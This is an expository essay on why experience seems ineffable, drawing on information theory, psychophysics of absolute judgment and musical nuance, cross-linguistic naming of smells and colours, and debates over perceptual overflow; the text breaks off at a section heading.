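# Information-theoretic and dynamical explanations of the ineffability of experience

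## What does it mean to call experience ineffable?

Something is ineffable if it resists full description. Theologians have long applied the word to God, and philosophers and cognitive scientists now also apply it to ordinary experiences, such as the smell of coffee. A coffee drinker can tell a friend who has never smelled coffee that it is dark, roasted, bitter and a bit like burnt toast. All of that may be true, but the friend still does not know the smell. Some explanations draw on information theory (the mathematics of messages) and dynamical systems theory (the mathematics of how states change over time). According to them, we should expect this failure in a physical system that has very detailed internal states but can pass only a little of that detail into memory and speech. Whether such an explanation works depends on what people mean when they call an experience ineffable, and they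 can mean quite different things.

*The Aroma of Coffee* (Mounce, 1989) takes its title from a passage in the *Philosophical Investigations* where Wittgenstein uses the coffee example. Wittgenstein asks whether we lack the words, what we lack them for, and how we got the idea that such a description must be possible at all. A description falls short only by some standard, and the coffee drinker could have several in mind. She may want to record everything she smelled, distinguish this smell from all others, or make the friend smell it too.

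### Ineffable to memory, to words, to a listener

An experience can be ineffable to memory, to words, or to another person. It is ineffable to memory when its details are lost before anyone tries to describe them. A person can easily tell two coffee roasts apart by sniffing them side by side, but an hour later may not know which of the two is in the cup. Metzinger and Walde, in *Commentary on Jakab's Ineffability of Qualia*, cite the philosopher Diana Raffman for the same limit in colour vision, where people can distinguish shades that they see together but cannot re-identify most of them later. An experience is ineffable to words when the person can still smell the coffee but has no word for some detail of it. It is ineffable to another person when even the best available words may lead the listener to imagine the wrong smell, because "burnt toast" reminds each listener of the toast they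 have smelled themselves.

In *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023) treat these as separate places where information is lost. They argue that calling an experience ineffable strictly means only that it contains more information than we can remember or report, which does not conflict with physics. They add that the claim depends largely on what "can" means, since a person can say the thousand words that a picture is supposedly worth.

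The verbal part of the problem divides further. In *Differential Ineffability and the Senses*, Levinson and Majid (2014) call a sensation codable in a language if the language has an expression that is true exactly when the sensation obtains. Blue is codable in English. Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, has no clear colour terms beyond white, red and black, so a speaker has to describe blue with something like "it looks like the shallow sea over sand". The hearer must guess how shallow the sea is, and whether the speaker means its colour or its texture. Codability is yes or no, but two related measures come in degrees. Brown and Lenneberg (1954) measured how efficiently people name a colour, by how long the name is, how quickly people produce it and how much they agree on it. Lantz and Stefflre (1964) measured how well the name serves the hearer, by having one person describe a colour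 and another pick it out of an array.

English describes smells poorly. "Stinky" and "fragrant" express whether the speaker likes the smell, and "smells like a rose" names a typical source. But the difficulty may lie mostly in getting from smells to words. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, people find it hard to retrieve a word when given an odour, yet words are reliable cues to odours. The word "coffee" alone may convey nearly all of the smell to a listener who knows it. When a description fails for a friend who doesn't know the smell, that is partly because of what the friend lacks.

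### In practice, in principle, and by acquaintance

Levinson and Majid call ineffability weak when one language, at one time, cannot express a sensation, and strong when no language can. For example, speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language without number or colour words, cannot say "seven red tins", but this is only weak ineffability because English speakers can. Languages also range from having a single abstract term for smell to having a dozen or more words for classes of odour, so part of the difficulty of describing the smell of coffee may be specific to English.

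Strong ineffability can mean either that no human language happens to code the sensation or that no possible language could. John Searle denied that there are any cases of the second kind, arguing that people can in principle say whatever they can think because they can always enrich their language. A counter-argument goes back to Nietzsche's remark about leaves. Every leaf differs from every other in indefinitely many ways, and the word "leaf" is useful because it ignores these differences, so no finite vocabulary could capture everything about a particular leaf. Levinson and Majid accept that this argument proves a practical limit but doubt that it proves more, because grammar lets speakers build ever longer descriptions and they can always coin new words. According to Ward's review of *Ineffability and its Metaphysics*, the philosopher Silvia Jonas defines ineffability more strictly, reserving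 the term for non-linguistic items that are impossible in principle to express in concepts or communicate by language.

Besides asking whether a description can capture an experience, we can ask whether it can give someone that experience. Zoltan Jakab, the philosopher on whom Metzinger and Walde comment, defines an experience as ineffable if someone who has never had it could not get it merely by understanding a description. A man blind from birth does not come to see red by hearing about it. Philosophers often illustrate this with Mary, Frank Jackson's imaginary colour scientist, who has studied colour from inside a black-and-white room and has never seen any.

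Length and precision make no difference to Jakab's test. Suppose a chemist listed every compound in the vapour above a cup of coffee, with the amounts. The list might distinguish that aroma from every other and allow a laboratory to reproduce it, but reading it would not make anyone smell coffee. A description can therefore be complete by one standard and still fail to produce the experience it describes, so an explanation of why descriptions are incomplete does not automatically explain that failure.

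### Being indescribable, seeming so, and saying so

An experience can exceed description without seeming to. People forget details of their breakfast, for example, mostly without any sense of loss. Someone may also feel that words have missed the essential thing when they have left out very little. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* uses the careful wording that some parts or properties of experience "seem" ineffable. Jonas also picks out her cases by how they seem. Yadav (2017) quotes her as saying that in these cases there appears to be "something meaningful and important lurking behind the linguistic barrier".

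Information loss bears directly on whether an experience is indescribable. Explaining why it also seems indescribable takes a further step, because a system can lose information without registering the loss. Ji and colleagues try to supply that step. The amount lost depends on brain states, so they think the brain could compute it approximately. This would provide a mechanism for people's reports that their description left something out.

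People also say that words fail them because it is a conventional expression. The literary scholar Ernst Robert Curtius described a convention of inexpressibility (in German, the *Unsagbarkeitstopos*), in which a writer exalts a subject by declaring it too great for language. The convention is very common in Baroque and Romantic literature and has a long history in religious writing. William James made ineffability a mark of mystical states. When a mystic or a lover says "I cannot describe it", we can't tell from the sentence alone whether they are reporting a failed attempt, a feeling that any attempt would fail, or neither.

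### Terms from the philosophy of mind

Phenomenal consciousness is the felt side of a mental state or, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, what it is like to be in it. Qualia (singular *quale*) are the felt qualities themselves, such as how red looks or coffee tastes. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, lists several other names philosophers use for the experiential side of consciousness, including "phenomenal property" and "what-it's-likeness". Some writers use "qualia" in a stronger sense, which implies, for instance, that these qualities are private or intrinsic. Daniel Dennett listed ineffability among the properties that qualia supposedly have.

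Ned Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. A person has access to a mental content when it is available for reasoning, speech and guiding action. A coffee drinker who thinks "this is stronger than yesterday's" has access to the strength of the coffee. Block thinks that people feel more than they have access to. *From structure to experience* notes that researchers still dispute whether one kind of consciousness can occur without the other.

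The explanatory gap is the apparent failure of physical descriptions to explain why an experience feels as it does. Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, introduced it by comparing two statements. "Heat is the motion of molecules" explains how heat does everything we associate with it, such as making mercury expand, and leaves nothing more to explain. "Pain is the firing of C-fibres" (a type of nerve fibre) also explains a good deal, including how injury leads to withdrawal, but not why the firing should feel like pain rather than something else, or feel like anything at all. Levine concluded that the gap is in our understanding, and that pain might still be the firing of C-fibres even if nobody can see why.

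Ineffability is the difference between a feeling and what a person can remember of it, put into words or convey to a listener. It is easily confused with the explanatory gap, which lies between a physical theory and a feeling. Ji and colleagues think ineffability is part of why people believe in the explanatory gap.

The hard problem is the problem of why felt experience accompanies physical processes at all. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers contrasts it with "easy" problems that a model of the right cognitive or neural mechanism would fully answer, even if finding the model takes a century or two. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) defines the meta-problem as the problem of explaining why we think that consciousness poses a hard problem. Ineffability is one possible explanation. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025)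 traces the puzzlement to the part of experience that words always fail to capture.

Illusionism is the view that phenomenal consciousness, as people usually conceive it, only seems to exist. Illusionists such as Keith Frankish and Daniel Dennett hold that no physical process could provide what this conception requires. They still need to explain why phenomenal consciousness seems to exist, including why people believe they have experiences they cannot describe. Realists about phenomenal consciousness may also want this explanation for their own reasons.

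### Bits, and how to lose them

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so learning how a fair coin landed is worth exactly one bit. The entropy of a variable *X* is the average number of bits needed to say which state *X* is in:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of each state. For a fair coin this gives 1 bit, and for a fair six-sided die about 2.58. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only about 0.47 bits, because anyone who guesses "heads" is usually right.

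Suppose now that someone throws the die behind a screen and calls out only "odd" or "even". The listener started with six equally likely faces and still has three, which leaves log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of uncertainty. This remainder is the conditional entropy H(X|Y), the average uncertainty left about the throw *X* once the listener knows the call *Y*. The call removed one bit, and that bit is the mutual information I(X;Y), the amount that throw and call share. The three quantities fit together as

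H(X|Y) = H(X) − I(X;Y)

or here 1.58 = 2.58 − 1. Channel capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably. If the thrower may only knock once or twice on the wall after each throw, the capacity is one bit per throw, and no code, however clever, gets every face across. If the listener mistakes one signal for the other at random one time in ten, the capacity drops to about 0.53 bits.

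Ji and colleagues identify the richness of an experience with its entropy, and its ineffability with its conditional entropy given an output *Y*. The output may be a memory or a verbal report, so a single experience can be ineffable to different degrees. They also point out that conditional entropy measures how well one thing identifies another, not how similar the two are. Suppose a second die has animals on its faces and is rigged so that each animal always comes up with the same number on the first die. Anyone who sees the cat then knows that the first die shows a four, so the conditional entropy is zero, even though a cat does not resemble a four.

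An account of ineffable experience therefore has to explain both why experience seems to contain a great deal and why it seems to resist description. Explaining one does not guarantee explaining the other. A thousand throws of a die contain about 2,585 bits, and a patient person can read them all out without losing any, whereas a single coin toss that nobody reports contains one bit, and the listener misses all of it. Theories of experience also separate richness from ineffability. Ji and colleagues trace ineffability to rich states that lose detail on the way to memory and speech, while Jakab traces the ineffability of a pure red to its simplicity, since it has no parts for a description to list. Metzinger and Walde reply that if red did have parts, language would convey only how they fit together and would still not convey the red.

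## Do we perceive finer differences than we can name?

People can tell far more colours apart than they have words for. In 1998 the colour scientists Michael Pointer and Geoffrey Attridge estimated that a person with normal vision can distinguish about 2.3 million. English has eleven basic colour terms, such as "red" and "brown". Levinson and Majid report that languages have between two and about fifteen basic terms, plus up to thousands of less common colour words. Picking out one of 2.3 million equally likely colours would take about 21 bits of information, but choosing one of eleven words gives at most 3.5 bits.

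A larger vocabulary would not close this gap by itself, because a speaker also has to know which word fits. As with the two coffee roasts, telling paint samples apart side by side is easy, but naming one alone means comparing it with a remembered colour. The Vatican has kept 30,000 labelled colour chips since the 1500s for reproducing mosaics, so in a sense it has 30,000 colour names. But a restorer would still have to hold the chips against the mosaic to find the right name.

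### Identifying one thing at a time

Absolute judgment is the identification of a single stimulus with nothing present to compare it with. In 1956 George Miller reviewed experiments that treated the person making such judgments as a communication channel. In one of them, Irwin Pollack played listeners one tone at a time and asked them to identify each by its assigned number. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but with five or more they often made mistakes. A choice among fourteen equally likely tones carries 3.8 bits, but the listeners' answers conveyed only about 2.5 bits, the equivalent of identifying six tones perfectly. The conditional entropy of the tone given the answer was therefore about 1.3 bits. Adding more tones would have increased this loss without increasing the information conveyed.

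Other single dimensions gave similar results:

| What people judged | Bits conveyed | Equivalent number of perfectly identified values |
|---|---|---|
| Saltiness | 1.9 | 4 |
| Loudness | 2.3 | 5 |
| Pitch | 2.5 | 6 |
| Hue | 3.1 | 9 |
| Position of a pointer on a line | 3.25 | 10 |

The experiments suggest that the difficulty lies in matching what one perceives to a remembered standard. Similarity between the tones does not explain the limit, because Pollack could change the range of frequencies by a factor of about 20 with little effect on the result. Listeners who could identify five high tones in one session and five low tones in another also could not identify all ten when he mixed them. A shortage of labels does not explain the limit either. In the pointer experiment, observers who could answer with any number from 0 to 100 conveyed about as much information as those who could use only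 the positions actually shown.

People can identify more things when those things differ in several ways at once. Pollack and a colleague made 15,625 different sounds by varying six properties, including pitch, loudness and location. Listeners conveyed 7.2 bits about the sounds, enough to distinguish about 150, although they judged each property less accurately than they would have judged it alone. For colours that varied in both hue and saturation, the estimate was 11 to 15 identifiable colours, close to the number of basic colour terms in the languages that have most. The match may be a coincidence, since speakers of languages with three colour words have the same kind of eyes, and some researchers explain colour vocabularies as efficient compression instead. The limit also varies between people. A musician with absolute pitch can identify 50 or 60 pitches, which Miller admitted he could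 not explain.

### Raffman on musical nuance

Raffman (1993), in *Language, Music, and Mind*, uses the gap between discrimination and identification to explain why listeners feel that music has taught them something they cannot put into words. She distinguishes three kinds of ineffability. Structural ineffability arises because listeners cannot always report the phrases and patterns into which their minds organise music, even though these affect how it sounds. Feeling ineffability arises because nobody can know how a piece sounds without having heard the relevant sounds at some point. Nuance ineffability, on which Raffman mainly rests her theory, concerns slight differences of pitch, timing, loudness and so on that listeners hear but cannot identify. She does not count ignorance of vocabulary as ineffability, such as never having learned the terms for different kinds of chord.

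Suppose a violinist plays a note very slightly above B flat. On Raffman's account, the listener's auditory system registers the pitch in fine detail, then fits the note into a schema, a stored grid of the twelve intervals of the Western chromatic scale. The smallest step in this grid is a semitone, the distance between neighbouring piano keys. The listener therefore hears the melody as a series of intervals, which is why people recognise a national anthem in any key. In a trained listener, the schema also links each interval to its name. The exact pitch reaches awareness too, but the schema has no category for it, so the listener can hear that the note is a bit high but may be unable to say which pitch it is.

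Most of her evidence comes from experiments on musical intervals by Edward Burns and Dixon Ward. In the laboratory, listeners can detect mistunings of between a sixth and a twentieth of a tone, so they can hear roughly three to ten steps within each semitone. Yet trained listeners generally could not reliably identify even quarter-tones, which lie halfway between semitones. Neither could Indian musicians, whose scales in theory include such small intervals.

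Several of Burns and Ward's subjects consistently identified one particular quarter-tone, and Raffman accepts that practice might add others, but she doubts that a listener's grid of categories could ever become as fine as hearing. We sort sounds into categories to reduce the amount of information, and having a category for every audible difference would defeat that purpose. The smallest difference a person can hear also changes with the loudness and length of the tone and with the listener's age and alertness, so it is hard to see what stable grid a listener could store. Moreover, we hear a mistuned fourth as a bad fourth. If we had a category for every nuance, we might hear it as a perfect example of something else, and nothing would sound out of tune.

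Raffman concludes from this that nuances are ineffable because we cannot remember them well enough to name them by ear. To learn a word for a sound by ear, a person has to recognise the sound when it comes again. Musicians could easily invent names such as "B-flat(10)" and "B-flat(11)", and an electronic tuner could apply them correctly. But a listener who heard one of these pitches tomorrow would not know which it was, so the names would be useless to her. Raffman later called this limit the memory constraint. Playing reference tones until one matches does not get round it, because that only identifies one sound by pointing to another.

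The argument works only if people hear the nuances, and some psychologists doubted that they do. Siegel and Siegel (1977) found that musicians called isolated intervals "in tune" about 80% of the time, whether the intervals were flat, sharp or correct. If listeners hear only the category of an interval, they hear no finer detail that they could fail to put into words. Raffman answers that orchestras spend minutes tuning and that musicians lose their jobs for playing out of tune. She also thinks that listeners are more sensitive to tuning in real music than in isolated intervals. Jamshed Bharucha and a colleague, for example, played subjects two chords and asked whether the second, which was sometimes off by an eighth of a tone, was in tune. Subjects were faster and more accurate when the chords were harmonically related. But Raffman concedes that listeners often miss large errors, so it is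 unclear how much unnameable detail they hear in an ordinary performance.

London (1994), a music theorist who reviewed the book, criticises a different part of it, the model of musical structure that Raffman borrows from Fred Lerdahl and Ray Jackendoff's grammar of tonal music. London objects that such a grammar specifies how the parts of a piece relate to each other, not how the music sounds, and has little bearing on nuance anyway. I think the second point helps Raffman as much as it hurts her, because the memory constraint depends only on the gap between discrimination and recognition.

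### Is "that shade" a concept?

Philosophers have argued about a version of this gap, asking whether perception represents only what the perceiver has concepts for. Gareth Evans, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), doubted that we have as many colour concepts as there are shades we can tell apart. Christopher Peacocke, in *A Study of Concepts* (1992), developed a theory in which experience can represent a shade, shape or distance more finely than the perceiver's concepts do. For example, someone whose most specific concept for a sample is "navy" still sees a particular shade of navy. Philosophers call this kind of content nonconceptual.

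John McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) that this argument overlooks concepts that need no special word. A person looking at the sample can think "that shade", and her thought is then exactly as fine-grained as what she sees. McDowell added that for this to be more than a gesture, her ability to recognise the shade must outlast the experience, if only briefly, so that she can still think about the shade once the sample is gone.

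Sean Kelly (2001) objected that people often fail this condition. A person may plainly see that two samples differ but, when shown one of them again a moment later, be unable to say which it is. She saw the shade but cannot re-identify it, so by McDowell's own test she had no concept of it. Here Raffman's memory constraint serves as an argument that experience is finer than even our "that shade" concepts.

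One reply to Kelly is that McDowell asked for very little. Memory for an exact shade may last a second or two before it blurs, and that would be enough. Experiments could settle how long it lasts, though Kelly needs only some cases in which it fails at once. Philippe Chuard (2006) argued more boldly that having a demonstrative concept does not require re-identification at all. While looking at a sample, a person can reason, "That shade is darker than the wall, and the wall is darker than the door, so that shade is darker than the door." Arguably, being able to use a thought in reasoning like this is enough for having a concept. But she may then have the concept only while she is looking. Riki Heck (2000) objected separately that a person can think "that shade" only because she already sees the shade, so the thought cannot be what gives her experience its detail.

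Even if McDowell is right that we can think about fine shades, his reply changes little about ineffability because it doesn't give us a way to describe them. "That shade" works for a listener who can see the sample too, but it conveys almost nothing over the telephone. Raffman makes the same point about music when she writes that you must show another listener what you know and cannot tell him.

### Smells, faces and colours across languages

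The memory constraint applies to differences too fine for a person to remember. But people also struggle to describe things they recognise easily. Most of us can recognise a friend's face after ten years but cannot describe it well enough for a stranger to pick her out at a station, so something other than memory must limit the description. Levinson and Majid suggest two possible causes. The brain may recognise faces in a specialised system that passes only the person's identity to the rest of the mind, or the problem may lie in language, which is bad at expressing exact proportions. We don't expect any language to have a word for a mouth wider than the distance between the pupils, for example.

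Comparing languages can help separate these causes, because a limit built into the brain should affect speakers everywhere. Majid and Burenhult (2014), in *Odors are expressible in language*, tested this with the Jahai, hunter-gatherers in the Malay Peninsula's rainforest whose language has about a dozen verbs for kinds of smell. Ten Jahai men and ten American men of similar age named 80 colour chips and 12 scratch-and-sniff odours, such as cinnamon, petrol and onion. The researchers let them answer freely and measured how much speakers agreed, how long their answers were and what kinds of words they used.

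The Americans agreed with one another much less about smells than about colours, while the Jahai agreed about equally on both. Jahai descriptions of smells averaged fewer than 5 letters, against about 66 for the Americans. One American, trying to name cinnamon, said "I can't get the word" and then settled on a brand of chewing gum. The Jahai used abstract words for 99% of their answers, whereas the Americans mostly named a source, such as a banana. The test odours were more familiar to the Americans. However, the samples were small, and the Jahai agreed about equally on smells and colours partly because they agreed less than the Americans did about colours. According to The Psychologist, the Maniq, another group, also have a rich smell vocabulary.

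In *The differential coding of perception in the world's languages*, Majid, Roberts and colleagues (2018) extended the comparison to 20 languages, three of them sign languages. They collected 44,091 descriptions of colours, shapes, sounds, textures, tastes and smells from 313 people. For each stimulus, they measured agreement as the probability that two descriptions drawn at random were the same. Ranking the senses by agreement produced 13 different orders across the 20 languages, whereas we would expect much the same order everywhere if the brain gave language better access to some senses than to others. Malay speakers agreed most about shapes and least about smells, and speakers of Umpila, an Australian language, did the reverse. None of the languages had the traditional Western order of sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell, although English came closest.

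Still, the orders were less varied than chance would produce, and most languages coded smell poorly. Agreement about smells averaged 0.31 among hunter-gatherers and 0.10 among everyone else, but the Umpila speakers were the only hunter-gatherers in the sample. Culture seems to matter for other senses too. For example, communities that made patterned pottery scored 0.51 for shapes, and the others scored 0.20. The pottery itself may not be responsible, since every community that made it also had leatherwork, and schooling was also associated with higher scores for shapes.

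These results suggest that English speakers' trouble with smells is largely weak ineffability, a feature of their language and habits. They don't count against Raffman, because speakers can agree on a word without conveying a particular smell. The Jahai verb *ltpɨt* covers various flowers, ripe fruit, perfume, soap and the bearcat, an animal that smells like popcorn, so two speakers who both use it have agreed on a category, much as two musicians agree on "B flat". Neither study tested whether people could identify finer differences within a category, and the memory constraint could hold for speakers of all 20 languages.

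### A red that everyone can name

Limits on memory and vocabulary don't fully explain why colours seem ineffable. If they did, the problem would arise mainly for unnamed shades, such as one between blue and green, and hardly at all for focal red, the red that people choose as the best example of the colour. Focal red is easy to name, and people can recognise it without remembering an obscure shade. Yet red is the philosophers' favourite example of ineffability, and by Jakab's test even the most typical red is ineffable to a man blind from birth.

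A listener can miss something about an experience even when the word for it loses no detail. Suppose a creature can see only two colours, one red and one green, and has a word for each. It never confuses or forgets them, so its words identify its experiences perfectly, and the conditional entropy of the experience given the word is zero. A blind listener could learn both words, and even which objects they apply to, without finding out how either colour looks. A defender of the account could say that our word "red" always leaves something out because it covers thousands of shades, but that reply doesn't apply to this creature's words.

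Raffman can place this case under feeling ineffability, but she says that this kind depends least on her psychological theory and mostly on conceptual analysis. Her model of vocabulary partly explains the case. She thinks that we store words for perceptible qualities together with a record of how those qualities look or sound. A sighted person who hears "red" retrieves her record of red, but a man blind from birth has no such record, so the word conveys the look of red to her and not to him. The model doesn't explain why no description, however long, could give him the missing record, or why a sighted person who is looking at focal red, and has exactly the right word for it, may feel that the word leaves out how it looks.

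## How much do we experience, and how much can we report?

A single patch of red is an unusually simple experience. Someone looking out of a café window sees people, signs and reflections at once, but can mention only one at a time. If experience contains that much, most of it will never reach speech, however good the speaker's vocabulary. Neuroscientists have estimated that information enters the eye far faster than people can express it in speech and action.

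### From the eye to the keyboard

In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues published an estimate of how much information the eye sends to the brain. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes their method. Koch's team recorded from seven types of ganglion cell, the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve, in guinea pigs and calculated that the animal's whole retina sends about 875,000 bits per second. A human retina has about a million ganglion cells, roughly ten times as many. If each carries about as much information as a guinea pig's, the human eye sends roughly 10 million bits per second, which Koch and colleagues compared to an Ethernet connection.

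Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, calculate an upper limit instead. Strong stimuli can make ganglion cells fire about 50 spikes (electrical pulses) per second, and each spike carries about 2 bits, so a million fibres could carry up to 100 million bits per second. The voltage of a cone, the receptor we use for daylight vision, varies over about 100 millivolts with about 1 millivolt of noise and can change about 20 times per second, which gives each cone a capacity of about 270 bits per second. The six million cones in one eye could therefore transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, so the retina must compress the signal at least tenfold before it leaves the eye.

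Speech is much slower. Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019) compared recordings in 17 languages. For each language, they estimated how unpredictable a syllable is, given the one before it, and multiplied this by the number of syllables per second. Languages with less informative syllables were spoken faster, so the rates clustered around 39 bits per second. But the calculation uses only the preceding syllable, so it misses much of the redundancy in language. A listener who has heard "once upon a" needs hardly any information to identify "time". Zheng and Meister account for more of this redundancy and estimate that comfortable English narration, at 160 words per minute, conveys about 13 bits per second. Neither figure includes tone of voice, which can convey the speaker's identity and mood.

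Zheng and Meister also estimate a rate for human behaviour in general. One of their examples is a skilled typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words per minute. That is two words per second, or ten keystrokes per second if a word has five characters. If the typist chose among 32 equally likely keys, each keystroke would carry 5 bits, for a total of 50 bits per second. But English is so predictable that a character carries only about one bit, as Claude Shannon estimated in 1951. The rate is therefore

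2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. Picking one of 1,000 takes about ten yes-or-no questions. Typists also depend on the redundancy and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

Other activities give broadly similar results:

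| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits studied in five minutes | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 characters per second at 1 bit each | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 12 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters per second at 1 bit each | 28–45 |
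| Recognising drawings of objects | Typically two objects, from about 1,000 possible, in half a second | 40 |

"About 10 bits per second" is therefore a rough figure for rates that differ by a factor of about nine. Zheng and Meister care more about the gap between these rates and the roughly one billion bits per second available at the cones. They call the ratio, about 100 million to one, the sifting number.

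Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, neuroscientists who study movement, published an objection in 2025. As Xie and Alanwar summarise it, the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which uses most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei had told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

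Zheng and Meister's paper discusses unconscious processing mainly in connection with learning. For example, experimenters partly rewired kittens' visual cortex by raising them among vertical stripes. Even if the kittens learned perfectly that edges lay within a range of 40 degrees rather than 180, they gained only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This discussion doesn't answer an objection about balance and walking, but that objection has little bearing on the figures for speech and deliberate choice, because most of the adjustments that keep a walker upright are not experiences that anyone tries to describe.

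### Why the ratio does not measure ineffability

The billion bits per second in the sifting number is the most that the cones could transmit in ideal conditions. Someone staring at a blank wall has the same cones but gets far less information from them. People also don't experience everything that their cones register, and in dreams they have visual experiences that don't come from their cones. The sifting number is therefore not a measure of ineffability, since it doesn't show that people feel a billion bits every second and can express only ten.

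The rate of ten bits per second includes only what matters to a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) defines it as the uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person removes each second. Zheng and Meister need a task because the entropy of behaviour otherwise depends on how finely one measures it. Scratching a toe, for example, produces more bits if we record the movement in microns than in centimetres. When the task is typing, we can treat different letters as different actions and ignore whether a keystroke takes 91 milliseconds or 92. The typist may also have a sore wrist, smell coffee and hear rain, but the rate leaves these experiences out because they don't affect the text.

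The content of experience is a third quantity, which neither rate measures. To calculate how ineffable an experience is in words, as the conditional entropy H(X|Y) of the experience X given the report Y, we would need to know which experiences a person could be having, how probable each is, and how her reports depend on them. We can't get any of this from the ratio of the two rates. Suppose a camera streams a billion bits per second from a traffic light while an observer calls out every change of colour. The observer produces less than one bit per second, yet anyone who hears the calls knows which light is on. Equal rates wouldn't guarantee a good report either, since a man could recite football scores at any speed without conveying anything about the coffee he is smelling.

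A slow channel can still transmit a long message. At 39 bits per second, an hour of speech carries about 140,000 bits. Slowness prevents a full description only if the experience changes or fades from memory before the speaker finishes.

### Sperling's letters and Block's argument

In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling showed people arrays of letters for a twentieth of a second. When he asked them to report everything, they managed a little over four letters on average, even if the array contained twelve. They often said that they had seen more but forgot the rest while reporting the first few. Sperling tested this by playing a high, medium or low tone just after the letters disappeared, to indicate which of three rows to report. With four letters in each row, people got about three of them right, whichever row he chose. They couldn't know in advance which row he would ask for, so they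 must have had about three-quarters of the array, or nine letters, available.

A random choice among the 21 consonants carries about 4.4 bits. Sperling's viewers therefore briefly had about 40 bits available, but a full report conveyed about 19. A tone that came a second late gave them almost no advantage.

In 2003, Rogier Landman, Henk Spekreijse and Victor Lamme found a longer-lasting memory store. They showed people eight rectangles, each horizontal or vertical, then a blank screen, then the rectangles again, sometimes with one turned. If a cue marking the rectangle that might have turned came only after the second display appeared, people did about as well as if they had remembered four of the eight. If the cue came during the blank interval, up to a second and a half after the first display disappeared, they did as well as if they had remembered six or seven.

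Ned Block uses these results to argue for overflow, the claim that phenomenal consciousness contains more than working memory can hold or a person can report. Working memory keeps about four such items ready for thought, action and speech. Sperling's viewers said they saw all the letters, and their reports after the tone showed that they had specific information about most of them. Block thinks the best explanation is that they experienced the particular shapes of nearly all the letters. On his account, the limit applies after experience, and the tone only determines which letters enter working memory.

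Critics accept the memory results but dispute what they show about experience. Hirschhorn and Mudrik review several alternatives in *More than words* (2024). The visual system may have kept most of the letters unconsciously until the tone brought some of them into consciousness. Or people may have had a vague experience of letter-like shapes, which the tone helped them resolve. In the case of the rectangles, someone might be aware that the display has changed without having consciously seen each rectangle.

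Block can reply that an unconscious store doesn't explain why people say they saw all the letters. But Vincent de Gardelle and colleagues (2009) found that these reports can be wrong. They repeated Sperling's task with false letters in rows that participants did not have to report. Participants still felt they had seen only real letters, which suggests they filled in part of the array from fragments and expectation.

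### A few details and the gist

In 2016 Michael Cohen, Daniel Dennett and Nancy Kanwisher offered an explanation of why experience seems rich even if there is no overflow. They argued that at a glance people see a few things in detail and the rest as gist and summary statistics. The gist is the overall meaning of a scene, such as "busy street". Summary statistics describe groups of things, such as the average size of the leaves on a hedge or the spread of their colours. A summary can cover the whole visual field, so no part of the scene seems empty. People can report it, and it takes far less information than a list of every leaf.

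An experiment by Zohar Bronfman and colleagues (2014) shows how hard it is to separate this view from Block's. They coloured the letters in a Sperling-style array, using similar colours in some rows and varied ones in others. People could judge how varied the colours were even in rows they did not have to remember, and doing so did not make them worse at recalling letters. Bronfman and colleagues took this as evidence that experience is rich, assuming that people must have experienced the individual colours to judge their variety. But variety is a summary statistic, and the visual system might compute it without making each colour conscious.

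Cohen and colleagues (2020) then tested how far people can trust their impression of a colourful world. Participants explored lifelike scenes in virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes. The researchers kept the colour wherever a participant was looking and removed it from the periphery. In the most extreme condition, less than 5% of the display was in colour, and almost a third of participants did not notice. Other participants, who knew about the manipulation and deliberately attended to the periphery, still missed the loss of colour over a large part of their view.

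This could mean that the periphery never looked as colourful as people supposed, or that it stopped looking colourful and they didn't notice. Inattentional blindness, in which people miss an obvious object because they are attending to something else, raises similar doubts. Some psychologists call it inattentional amnesia, suggesting that people see the object and immediately forget it. On either interpretation of the colour experiment, a person's conviction that their experience is full of detail is weak evidence that it is.

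Zheng and Meister go further and call the impression of rich detail an illusion. If you fix your eyes on one letter of a page, you can recognise only a few letters on either side. The edges of a scene seem sharp because whenever you look there to check, you find detail. Zheng and Meister explain in the same way why some people believe their inner life is much richer than they can express. A person could have any one of about 1,000 thoughts in the next second, and they suggest this makes the person feel able to have them all at once. The experiments on peripheral vision support the claim about visual detail. The claim about inner life depends more on the ten-bit figure, which also leaves out sensations the typist feels, such as her sore wrist.

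Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021), in *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, object to this way of arguing. They defend integrated information theory, which explains consciousness by a system's causal structure rather than by what the system does. They give the example of a viewer who is briefly shown dozens of dashed ovals on a dark screen. The viewer reports many ovals all over the screen but can't say where each one was or which of them overlapped. An experimenter might conclude that the viewer saw only a handful against a vast background. Ellia and colleagues reply that people can report things because they experience them, and it doesn't follow that they experience only what they report. That seems right, but it doesn't show that each oval had a definite place in the viewer's experience. They would have to rely on introspection to show that, and the false letters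 and the missing colours have made introspection harder to trust.

### Tests that allow more answers

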